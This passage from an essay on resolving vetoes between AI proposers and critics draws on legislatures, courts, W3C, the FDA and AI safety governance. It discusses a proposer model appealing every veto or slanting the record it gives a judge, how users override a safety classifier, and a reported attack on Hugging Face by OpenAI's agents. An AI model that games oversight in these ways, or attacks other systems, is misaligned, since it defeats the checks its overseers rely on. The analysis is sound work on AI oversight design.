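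Republicans held 53 seats, so a handful of defectors was enough to protect the 60-vote rule. Senator Kevin Cramer suggested that another 25 or 30 colleagues opposed the change but were unwilling to say so, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Three months before Republicans lost their majority, Senator John Curtis argued that if his party abolished the rule, the next majority would destroy the party's agenda.

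Some senators have changed sides on the filibuster. Mike Lee signed a letter defending it in 2017 and led the campaign against it in 2026. John Fetterman, a Democrat, campaigned in 2022 to abolish it but now defends it as a protection against Trump.

Senators have a reason to preserve a rule they could abolish, because they expect to lose power someday. An AI proposer has no such reason, because it doesn't expect to become the critic, so a pipeline needs formal limits on who can change its thresholds.

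Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, enough to change the filibuster rule but four short of the 60 needed to end debate, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). The progressive group Indivisible wants them to break the filibuster on the first day of the new session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). On 1 December, however, Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the rule. Schumer has not committed either way since the election.

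*Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) forecasts that the question of abolishing the filibuster probably won't come to a head before the 2028 election. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so abolishing it would help Democrats pass few laws before then. Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines have a more modest proposal, which needs 67 votes. It would keep the 60-vote threshold, cut the time after cloture from 30 hours to 12, and let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority.

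### The case for and against the 60-vote rule

Supporters argue that the rule makes the majority negotiate. In early 2026, Democrats refused to advance funding for immigration enforcement after federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota. Republicans couldn't pass the funding alone, and the Senate eventually agreed to fund the rest of the Department of Homeland Security separately. But the House passed a different bill and the department remained shut down, as KIOS reported. The rule gave the minority real influence, but some employees who had nothing to do with the dispute went weeks without pay.

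The rule also makes laws more stable, because a new majority can't easily reverse what the last one did. AMAC's *Six Weeks Left* (2026) quotes an interview in which Thune said that it "gives a minority in the country a voice". Long debates can also inform the public.

Critics reply that the minority can be very small. Gréta Bedekovics of the Center for American Progress calculated that senators from the 21 least populous states, with 11% of the country's population, can block almost any bill. She also points to the filibuster's use against civil rights laws. Thune has claimed that the founders designed the Senate this way, but the political scientist Sarah Binder testified that the filibuster arose by mistake. In 1806, the Senate removed its procedure for ending debate by simple majority, and senators later exploited its absence.

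Another objection is that negotiation may fail even when a compromise exists. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell That the Democrats Are Going to* predicts that Democrats will rarely find four Republicans to end a debate, because whoever supplied the sixtieth vote would face a well-funded primary challenger in the next election. This is a partisan commentator's forecast, but the incentive is plausible. The deciding senator resembles Krehbiel's veto pivot, but fears voters at home more than the contents of the bill.

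The argument that delay allows debate is weaker than it once was. Senators used to have to keep speaking to delay a bill, and Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against the Civil Rights Act of 1957. Today a senator can object without speaking at length. Van Hollen wrote that extended debate "is different than blocking legislation while sitting at home", and Lee wants to make objectors speak again.

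The need for debate justifies a guaranteed period for discussion, which the waiting period and the 30 hours already provide, but not a requirement of 60 votes to end the discussion. That requirement depends on valuing stability and minority influence, which are concerns for a legislature. In a pipeline, a critic should have a fair chance to explain its objection but should need a new reason or new evidence to prolong the discussion.

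### A veto that expires

Another solution is to let a veto lapse after a fixed time. Until 1911, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, could reject bills that the elected House of Commons had passed. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced most of this veto with a power to delay. The Lords could hold up a money bill, which deals only with taxes or public spending, for one month. Most other bills that began in the Commons could become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions and one year.

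The Commons used this procedure for seven Acts between 1914 and 2004. Two Acts of 1914 provided for Irish home rule and ended the Church in Wales's status as the established church. The third was the Parliament Act 1949 itself. The other four dealt with war crimes trials (1991), European Parliament elections (1999), an equal age of consent for gay men (2000) and hunting with dogs (2004). As with overrides in Congress, the procedure can matter even though it is rarely used. It gives the Lords a reason to settle for amendments and the Commons a reason to grant some of them to avoid the delay.

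The 1949 Act also shows that a procedure can be used to change its own terms if nothing in it prevents this. The Commons used the 1911 procedure to shorten the delay that the 1911 Act had given the Lords. Supporters of hunting later argued in court that this was invalid, but they lost in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). The 1911 Act still lets the Lords veto any bill that extends the maximum life of a Parliament. Several judges in *Jackson* said the Commons could not get around this exception by using the procedure to delete it and then postponing an election.

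Delay tests a government's commitment, because it has to spend parliamentary time on the bill again and may face an election first. A model loses almost nothing by waiting and resubmitting a proposal, so its persistence is weak evidence that the proposal is safe. If all 140 vetoes in the running example simply expired, the 45 harmful proposals would do 900 units of harm, compared with the 95 units lost when every veto is final. Expiring vetoes would do better than final ones only if something else stopped at least 41 of the 45 harmful proposals, even assuming that the delay did no harm and every harmless proposal eventually went ahead. An expiry date makes sense only if useful evidence is likely to arrive before then, for example because a test is still running.

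### When a pipeline runs out of attempts

AI pipelines usually end these disputes with a retry budget or a limit on the number of turns. This stops the proposer and critic from arguing forever, but the result depends on which rule applies once the limit is reached. Three recent systems use different rules.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system that simulates how atoms behave in materials. Its agents write and run the simulations, and two GPT-5 critics review each subtask. Each critic can vote Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A Malicious vote means that the agent appears to have fabricated its results, and one such vote fails the subtask immediately. One Reject vote, or a Concern vote from both critics, sends the work back for revision.

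Paimon gives the critics two turns. If they still call for a revision after that, the subtask fails, so the agent can't get a disputed result accepted by holding out until the limit. By default, Paimon then clears the agent's memory and tries the subtask once more. If that fails too, the model that coordinates the work receives a summary of the critics' last feedback and can change the plan.

Treating the dispute as a failure suits this work because a failed subtask is visible, and Park and colleagues worry most about silent errors, where a simulation finishes normally but gives plausible, wrong results. Adding the critics raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95% in one test and from 19% to 34% in a harder one. But the tests covered only scripts the critics had passed, so they don't show how many good scripts the critics stopped.

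*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the dispute to a person instead. The system recommends corrections to the machining of titanium rotor blades. Its critic checks that every number comes from a calculation tool, that every cited constraint has supporting evidence, and that the proposed adjustments are physically plausible and within safety limits. The critic can accept a recommendation, ask for a revision or escalate.

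If the recommendation still fails these checks when the budget runs out, the critic must escalate to a person, who receives the recommendation, the failed checks and a short list of the information needed to settle them. A person can also override the critic, and the system records the decision. This adds little work, because people already review every recommendation before using it.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the voting rule instead. In this system, three agents debate whether an article of law supports a given legal claim. The consensus version first requires all three to agree, but at the turn limit it accepts a supermajority of more than 66%, which two of the three agents can provide. Two agents can therefore overrule the third by holding their position until the limit.

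The running example shows how much the choice could matter. The table assumes that the proposer has used up its attempts on all 140 vetoed proposals without making any safer, and that the voting reviewers are independent and right 80% of the time.

| What happens at the limit | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The task fails | 95 |
| A person who is right 90% of the time decides | 99.5 |
| A person who is right 95% of the time decides | 49.8 |
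| Two of three reviewers can override | 103.5 |
| The veto expires | 900 |

With these losses, a person must judge more than about 90.5% of the disputed proposals correctly to do better than letting the tasks fail. Requiring only two out of three to agree, instead of all three, is worse than letting the tasks fail, although it may suit a legal question where the two mistakes are equally bad. Successful revisions would reduce the loss under every rule, but more attempts give the critic more chances to pass a harmful proposal by mistake.

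### Does stricter agreement improve a debate between models?

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for models to reach a joint answer. Three agents discussed each question, all running the small model Llama 3 8B but with different expert personas. Under the consensus rules, they worked towards a shared answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they held three rounds of discussion and then voted on competing answers.

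The first three tasks in the table mainly test knowledge. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

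| Task | One model, reasoning step by step | Majority | Supermajority | Unanimity | Voting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 36.4 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 31.1 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 54.8 |

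The strictness of the consensus rule made little difference. On each task, the three levels scored within 3.5 points of one another, and repeated runs of a single rule sometimes varied by about as much. With three agents, two are enough for either a majority or a supermajority, so those two levels seem to be the same rule, and the 3.5-point gap between them on StrategyQA is probably noise.

The choice between consensus and voting mattered more. Consensus did slightly better on the knowledge tasks, while voting was 13 points ahead on SQuAD 2.0 and 26 points ahead on MuSR. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches individual mistakes, whereas voting keeps different lines of reasoning open. Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the text, so the right response is to withhold one, which is the closest the experiment comes to a veto. Consensus did better than voting on these questions,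 and stricter rules did best.

Approval voting let each agent support as many answers as it liked. It produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often supported every answer. Models this agreeable could also be too willing to approve an override.

When the agents had to discuss StrategyQA questions for a set number of rounds before voting, from one to ten, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

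Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026, mostly with newer models, on 264 yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions. The single-model column shows the best result from several ways of prompting one model, including taking the majority of three separate answers.

| Model | Best single-model method | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
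| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Voting did better with the two smaller models and consensus with the two larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that weaker models agree with one another too easily, while stronger ones can correct one another's mistakes. But consensus and voting differed by only 2 to 4 points, and some averages varied by about 3 points between runs. Debate also made the weakest model less accurate and gave the strongest no advantage over working alone.

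Even the strongest of these models is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently to disagreement. Both experiments also treat all wrong answers as equally harmful, so their results can't be used to set an override threshold where a wrongful pass is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block.

Both studies found similar results for longer discussions. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as discussions went from one round to five, and agents reinforced one another's mistakes. A pipeline can therefore keep discussions between reviewers short and allow another round only when someone has new evidence, such as a test result or a record the reviewers had not seen.

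## Appealing a veto to a higher authority

One person or a small group usually decides an appeal to a higher authority, so the appeal helps only if they know more than the reviewer, have more time or are better at the task.

An appeal process needs rules for who may appeal, who hears the appeal, what record they see and how much they must defer to the reviewer. In a pipeline, the proposer is the obvious party to bring an appeal. A company that appeals to a court pays lawyers and waits for months, so it tends to appeal the cases it thinks it can win. A model acting as proposer pays nothing and may appeal all 140 vetoes in the running example, and then an appeal is no evidence that a proposal is harmless. A cap on appeals would make the proposer choose which vetoes to appeal, but its choices are informative only if it can identify which of its proposals are harmless.

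The judge should not be accountable for the proposer's results, because that would give the judge a reason to approve proposals the critic blocks. If the proposer writes the summary that the judge reads, the proposer can leave out whatever worried the critic. It is safer for the controller to assemble a record containing the original proposal, the critic's reasons and the evidence each side used.

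### How much deference courts give

Deference is the weight that the judge gives to the reviewer's conclusion. Courts have worked out several levels of it, called standards of review, for appeals against earlier decisions. The main ones in American federal courts are:

| Standard | Typical use | When the higher court reverses |
|---|---|---|
| De novo ("afresh") | Questions of law | It reaches a different answer |
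| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | It is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake |
| Substantial evidence | Many findings of fact by government agencies | No reasonable person could have made the finding on that record |
| Abuse of discretion | Decisions about running a trial | The decision was outside the range of reasonable choices |

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court defined a clearly erroneous finding as one that leaves the appeals court with a "definite and firm conviction" that the lower court was mistaken. Under *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), an appeals court must accept a finding that is plausible given the whole record, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently.

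The standards differ because the lower court has an advantage on only some questions. A trial judge watches the witnesses testify, while the appeal judges usually have only a transcript. The trial judge knows nothing about the meaning of a statute that the appeal judges don't, and different courts need to apply it consistently.

A pipeline can make the same distinction between findings of fact and interpretations of policy. If a critic blocks a refund because payment records show that the customer has already received one, an overrider who can't check those records should rarely reverse that finding. If the critic blocks the refund because it interpreted the refund policy as excluding gift cards, the overrider can read the policy and decide afresh.

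Standards of review stated in words are imprecise. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court compared the clear-error standard with the more lenient one for agency findings. It had found no case in which a reviewing court conceded that the choice between them would have changed the result. A pipeline with known error rates can use a numerical threshold instead.

### What too little deference costs

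Overriding the veto in the running example requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9.5, mostly because of the weight given to the veto. A judge who gives the veto no weight would release a proposal at a ratio of about 1.05.

To compare levels of deference, suppose one judge hears all 140 appeals and finds evidence of varying strength, some of it misleading. The judge would be right 84% of the time if asked only whether the evidence points towards harm or away from it. We use the standard signal detection model, in which the strength of evidence follows one bell curve for harmless proposals and another for harmful ones. We also assume the judge's errors are independent of the critic's.

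| How the judge treats the veto | Likelihood ratio required | Harmless proposals released (of 95) | Harmful proposals released (of 45) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | n/a | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Gives it no weight | 1.05 | 79.3 | 6.9 | 152.9 |
| Gives it the right weight | 9.5 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 67.3 |
| Reverses only on very strong evidence | 100 | 9.2 | 0.02 | 86.3 |

Allowing appeals to the same judge can lead to better results than a final veto or much worse ones, depending on how much the judge defers to the reviewer. Deferring too much is the less harmful mistake here because, apart from the resources spent hearing appeals, it can never do worse than allowing no appeals.

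How much weight a judge should give the veto depends on how much the judge's evidence overlaps with the critic's. A judge who sees everything the critic saw, and interprets it at least as well, should decide afresh, because giving weight to the veto would count the same evidence twice. Full deference is appropriate when the judge has different evidence, such as a test result, and cannot check what the critic saw.

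### An appeal decided on a written record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops technical standards for the web, and its working groups make decisions by consensus. Someone who still disagrees with a decision can file a Formal Objection. W3C staff then have 90 days to investigate and mediate, looking for a solution that nobody objects to. If they can't find one, the W3C Council either overrules the objection, which leaves the decision in force, or sustains it, which cancels the decision.

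The Council works mainly from a report by the Team. The report sets out the decision, the objection, both points of view and the failed attempts at a settlement, and it may recommend an outcome. Both sides can review it first, and anyone who still considers it unfair can write up their own view. The Team isn't always neutral. It drafts the charters for new working groups, so when someone objects to a charter, the Team both defends the decision and writes the report on it.

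W3C describes the Council as a combination of the Team, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't, and the chair can break a tie. They can ask for more information, but objectors have to make their own case. An objector doesn't need incontrovertible proof, but someone who writes only that a feature is "bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to do the research. W3C's reasons include speed and workload. If the Council built objectors' arguments for them, more people would bring disputes to it, and it would end up making decisions that belong to the working groups.

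This burden is the reverse of the one in the running example, where the override needs the stronger evidence. The difference is reasonable. Under the Council's guidelines, members should give proper weight to a working group's consensus decision, since many people have already examined it, but a proposal in a pipeline may have no support except from the model that wrote it.

If the Council sustains an objection, it can suggest a repair but cannot dictate one, and the working group designs the new version. An AI overrider with the same limit could not replace correct proposals with worse ones, as reviewers did in Ali's experiment.

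As of July 2026, W3C listed ten cases under its formal process. The Council overruled the objection in five and upheld it in one. It settled three by a shortcut in which every potential member either agreed to adopt the Team's recommendation or gave up their seat. In the remaining case, members voted to let W3C's chief executive decide. The list also includes five earlier experimental councils but doesn't give their outcomes.

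These figures don't measure how often objectors are wrong, because disputes that the Team settled never reached the Council, and in at least two of the five overruled cases only some of the original objections remained. The list does show that an appeal body can operate without often reversing a group's decision. The outcomes alone don't show whether this one should have done so more often.

### Two W3C cases

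The objection that succeeded concerned the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. W3C had proposed marking the specification as obsolete. In February 2025, a member objected that developers were actively using it. The main complaints about the API were that only one implementer supported it, that it raised privacy problems and that it might belong in another specification. The member argued that W3C could deal with all three without declaring it obsolete.

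The Council agreed that the specification should keep its status. Le Hégaret announced the result in *Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* in September 2025, seven months after the objection. The Council encouraged the working group to address the privacy and security concerns and to document how well the API works in practice. It also warned that some members would probably object to continuing the work without a plan for several major browsers to adopt it, a question it had not tried to settle. A pipeline could likewise reverse one decision without treating every related concern as resolved.

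The 2026 case concerned Digital Credentials, a specification that lets browsers present documents such as mobile driving licences. Developers also need part of a paid ISO standard to follow it. The objector argued that this would make the specification harder to review and implement, and that W3C would lose a chance to press for free access to the standard.

According to W3C, the Council agreed that the cost was a serious problem but unanimously overruled the objection. Governments already issue credentials based on the ISO standard. Leaving out the standard would have excluded those credentials, and developers might have kept using less consistent and less secure methods. The Council judged that this would do more harm than the restricted access, so it allowed the reference as a "narrow exception".

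Several details of the case would suit an AI appeal. Marcos Cáceres, an editor of the specification, would have sat on the Council but gave up his seat. Members who agreed with the result but would simply have endorsed the Team's report recorded that view separately. The Council also recommended a clearer rule for future cases, under which a working group would have to explain why it needs a restricted document, whether a free alternative exists, what the specification would lose without the reference, who would be unable to review or implement it, and what could reduce the problem. An overrider that keeps granting the same exception could likewise propose a change to the critic's policy, so that a published rule governs later proposals.

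### When officials overrule their reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to vote on some new drugs. Their votes are advisory, so a vote against a drug is not strictly a veto. But FDA officials who approve the drug anyway face the same question of what they know that the experts didn't as someone overruling a veto would.

In November 2020, an advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Its later analysis of fuller data found slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. The committee voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

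The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on a different argument. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and officials considered this reasonably likely to slow the disease. That is the test for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The committee had not voted on whether aducanumab met this test.

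Three committee members resigned. In 2022, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. The same year, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". One problem was that FDA staff had worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the committee, although the committee also received a critical review by an FDA statistician. In January 2024, Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

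Without that trial, nobody can say with confidence whether the approval was a wrongful pass. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, which gives the FDA's argument some support but doesn't show that aducanumab worked. The stronger criticism is that the officials changed the question after the reviewers had answered it, and that the proposer had helped to write the record. When an appeal relies on a new argument, the overrider can send that argument to the reviewer before deciding.

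A superior can also overrule reviewers who want to approve something. In May 2025, the FDA approved COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for people aged 65 and over, and for those aged 12 to 64 only if they had a condition that put them at higher risk. Documents the FDA later released show that its reviewers had favoured approval for everyone aged 12 and over, but Vinay Prasad, who headed the agency's vaccine centre, overruled them. He argued that the threat from COVID-19 had declined and that the benefit to healthy younger people was too uncertain to outweigh rare harms. He gave these reasons in memoranda, so outsiders can compare them with the reviewers' case.

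In a pipeline, appeals against approvals could catch some of the harmful proposals that the critic lets through, but they need a threshold too. The critic in the running example passes 5 harmful and 855 harmless proposals. Stopping one of these proposals is worthwhile only if the new evidence is at least 8.6 times as probable for a harmful proposal as for a harmless one. Reversing an approval therefore takes almost as much evidence as reversing a veto.

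### Who can overrule an AI company's safety reviewers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks from advanced models, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about what a model can do and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

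The group therefore only advises and has no veto. It can't block a decision by delay either, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. The policy explicitly rules out such a "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. When changes to the policy are proposed, the group again makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or require a different course of action. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. The final appeal therefore goes to people outside management, but the policy gives the advisory group no explicit right to appeal, so the board has to learn of a disagreement and choose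 to act.

The policy also sets no standard for how much the chief executive must defer to the group. The group's recommendations must inform the decision, but the chief executive can depart from them without any particular kind of evidence. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. These measures help others in the company notice an override, but they don't make it harder for the chief executive to overrule the group.

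These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still referred readers to them for details of how the company governs deployment. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the policy would change. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, but this wording doesn't give the group a veto.

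### Escalation to a person in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, the higher authority is the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval of each action. This keeps mistaken blocks from stopping the work indefinitely. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might block some harmless actions and allow some risky ones. However, a user's approval in auto mode is not meant to override hard denies.

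Users have authority over their own files and passwords, but this doesn't make them good at recognising a dangerous command. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

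The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, testers approved 800, or about 85%. They caught only six that the classifier had missed. If the testers had been able to override the classifier on appeal, they would have released most of the commands it correctly blocked.

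Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it published the study when it was making auto mode the default. It gives no comparable figure for how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, so the study compares only how often harmful commands were allowed. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

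### Does an approval add any evidence?

Claude Code users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts, and the testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. If we treat the ordinary prompts as harmless, an approval has a likelihood ratio of

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.1

An override in the running example needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in the proposal's favour. One approval at these rates would reduce the chance that a vetoed proposal is harmful only from about 32% to 30%. Even if approvals were independent, it would take 20 people, all in favour, to reach that ratio.

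The table shows what would happen if people with these approval rates decided all 140 vetoes, assuming a 97% approval rate for harmless proposals throughout.

| Reviewer | Dangerous proposals stopped | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto stands, no escalation | 100% | n/a | 95 |
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | 1.17 | 750 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 1.12 | 780 |
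| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.02 | 858 |

A person who approves 97% of harmless proposals would have to stop about 90% of the harmful ones to do better than leaving every veto in place. A refusal from the same person is much more informative than an approval. Because people rarely refuse an ordinary prompt, a refusal multiplies the odds that the proposal is harmful by about 4.5.

These calculations combine data from two populations. The 97% comes from real users facing ordinary prompts, a few of which may have been dangerous, and the 86.4% comes from paid testers. Neither group was deciding an appeal. A user who has just seen the classifier block several actions may look more carefully than a tester who had no warning. Auto mode also shows people far fewer prompts than manual review does, so they may be less tired when one appears. But once the fallback begins, the user approves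 one action after another, which is when the testers got worse.

How a request is presented also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than concern about danger, but they show that people don't approve everything the agent proposes. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which is often hard to tell from a single command.

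An escalation can therefore borrow from the plan screen by grouping the blocked actions into one request that explains their goal, why the classifier blocked them and anything the user could not undo. If an action affects other people, such as changing a shared database, the request can go to a colleague who is not waiting for the task to finish.

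## Breaking a tie between proposer and reviewer

A pipeline with one proposer and one critic has two votes, so every veto creates a one-to-one tie. In the running example, this happens 140 times in 1,000 proposals. Stopping the pipeline at a veto settles the tie in the critic's favour.

A third voter ends the deadlock, because three yes-or-no votes cannot tie. The proposer supports everything it submits and the reviewer has already refused, so the third voter alone decides each of the 140 vetoed proposals. The proposer's vote adds no evidence to a 2–1 majority for approval, because it would have been the same for a harmful proposal.

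### Free to choose or bound to a default

The vice president of the United States presides over the Senate and votes only when the senators are equally divided. The vice president can vote either way, and a tied motion fails without that vote. Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate* counts 309 such votes between 1789 and January 2026. Kamala Harris cast 33 of them, more than any other vice president, and twelve vice presidents cast none.

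A tie-breaker with this freedom need not be neutral. Vice President JD Vance had helped gather Senate votes for President Trump's cabinet nominees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance casts second tiebreaking vote to kill Trump tariffs rebuke*. In April 2025, a resolution against Trump's tariffs failed on a tied vote, and Vance then broke a second tie to stop its supporters from bringing it back. Senator Tim Kaine, a cosponsor of the resolution, told reporters that the vote showed the public "who is to blame for this", KEYT reported. A vice president has a reason to be careful because voters can hold them responsible, which isn't true of a model.

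The chair of a W3C Council can also break a tie either way. But W3C expects the Council's report to answer each argument in the objection, and members who disagree with the decision can publish a minority opinion.

The Speaker of the House of Commons may break a tie either way, but in practice follows a convention. In 1862, Speaker John Evelyn Denison broke a tie over a House of Lords amendment by supporting the bill as the Commons had passed it. A later Speaker followed that precedent in 1976. He told MPs that his discretion was "absolute", but that Speakers by convention try not to make the House's decision final, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1976 vol 919 cc659-63* (1976).

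This practice is known as Speaker Denison's rule. Under the principles listed in Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote*, the Speaker votes for further discussion where possible and otherwise avoids creating a majority that the members did not produce. The Canadian Parliamentary Review describes such a vote as handing the question back to the members.

In April 2019, MPs tied 310–310 on whether to take control of parliamentary time for another round of votes on Brexit. It was the first tie in a major vote since 1993, according to the Institute for Government. The Speaker voted no because "important decisions should not be taken except by a majority", as Parallel Parliament's *Lord McLoughlin* (2019) records.

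The two principles can lead to opposite votes on the same bill. The Speaker would vote for it at an early stage, so that debate can continue, and against it at the last stage.

A pipeline can implement this rule in a few lines of code, without a third model. While the proposer has attempts left, a tie sends the proposal back for revision. When the attempts run out, the veto stands. The rule adds no new evidence, so it can't correct a critic's mistake, but a persuasive argument from the proposer also can't make it produce a bad decision.

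Breaking ties in favour of the existing position can be risky. If a faulty program is charging customers twice and the proposer wants to switch it off, a veto leaves it running. For actions like this, the designer should choose the default by asking which mistake would do less harm and be easier to undo.

### How accurate a lone tie-breaker must be

Suppose two independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and they disagree in the other 32%. If a third reviewer of the same accuracy settles the disagreements, the share of correct decisions is

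0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6%

A coin toss would settle half of the disagreements correctly, for an overall accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 80%. That is no better than one reviewer, so the improvement comes entirely from the third reviewer's judgement. The 4% of cases in which both reviewers are wrong never reach the tie-breaker.

Real pairs of reviewers may disagree much less often. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, pairs of human readers disagreed on 0.2% to 10.3% of eye photographs, depending on the disease, while pairs of one human and one AI disagreed on 1.8% to 11.2%. For blocked veins in the retina, replacing a human with AI raised disagreement to 7.3%, from at most 0.3%. When disagreement is low, breaking ties takes little work, but it can also mean that both reviewers miss the same things.

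The 89.6% figure weights both kinds of mistake equally. The table shows what different tie-breakers would do with the 140 vetoes in the running example, first with this equal weighting and then with a wrongful pass counted as 20 times as bad as a wrongful block.

| How the tie is settled | Expected loss, equal costs | Expected loss, 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The veto stands | 95 | 95 |
| The proposal goes ahead | 45 | 900 |
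| Coin toss | 70 | 497.5 |
| Tie-breaker right 80% of the time | 28 | 199 |
| Tie-breaker right 90% of the time | 14 | 99.5 |
| Tie-breaker right 95% of the time | 7 | 49.8 |

A tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time cuts the loss by more than two thirds when the two kinds of error are equally harmful, but more than doubles it when one is 20 times as harmful as the other.

A lone tie-breaker must be right more than about 90.5% of the time to do better than the veto, as must the person who decides when a pipeline runs out of attempts. At that accuracy, a single approval just reaches the likelihood ratio of 9.5 required for an override.

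That figure assumes equal accuracy on harmful and harmless proposals. The very cautious reviewers described earlier approve 40% of harmless proposals and 2% of harmful ones. As tie-breaker, one of them would decide only 59% of the disputed cases correctly, yet would reduce the expected loss to 75. Ranking candidates for tie-breaker by a single accuracy score can therefore put them in the wrong order.

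### Arbitration in breast screening

In the UK's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. When they disagree, arbiters make the final decision, and some centres also send them every agreed recall. A recall works much like a veto, since the woman can't get a normal result unless the arbiters overrule it.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers could also count cancers found between screenings or at the next one.

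The table shows what happened to the AI's recalls. The first two totals are estimates based on the percentage of women for whom the AI marked at least one suspicious area.

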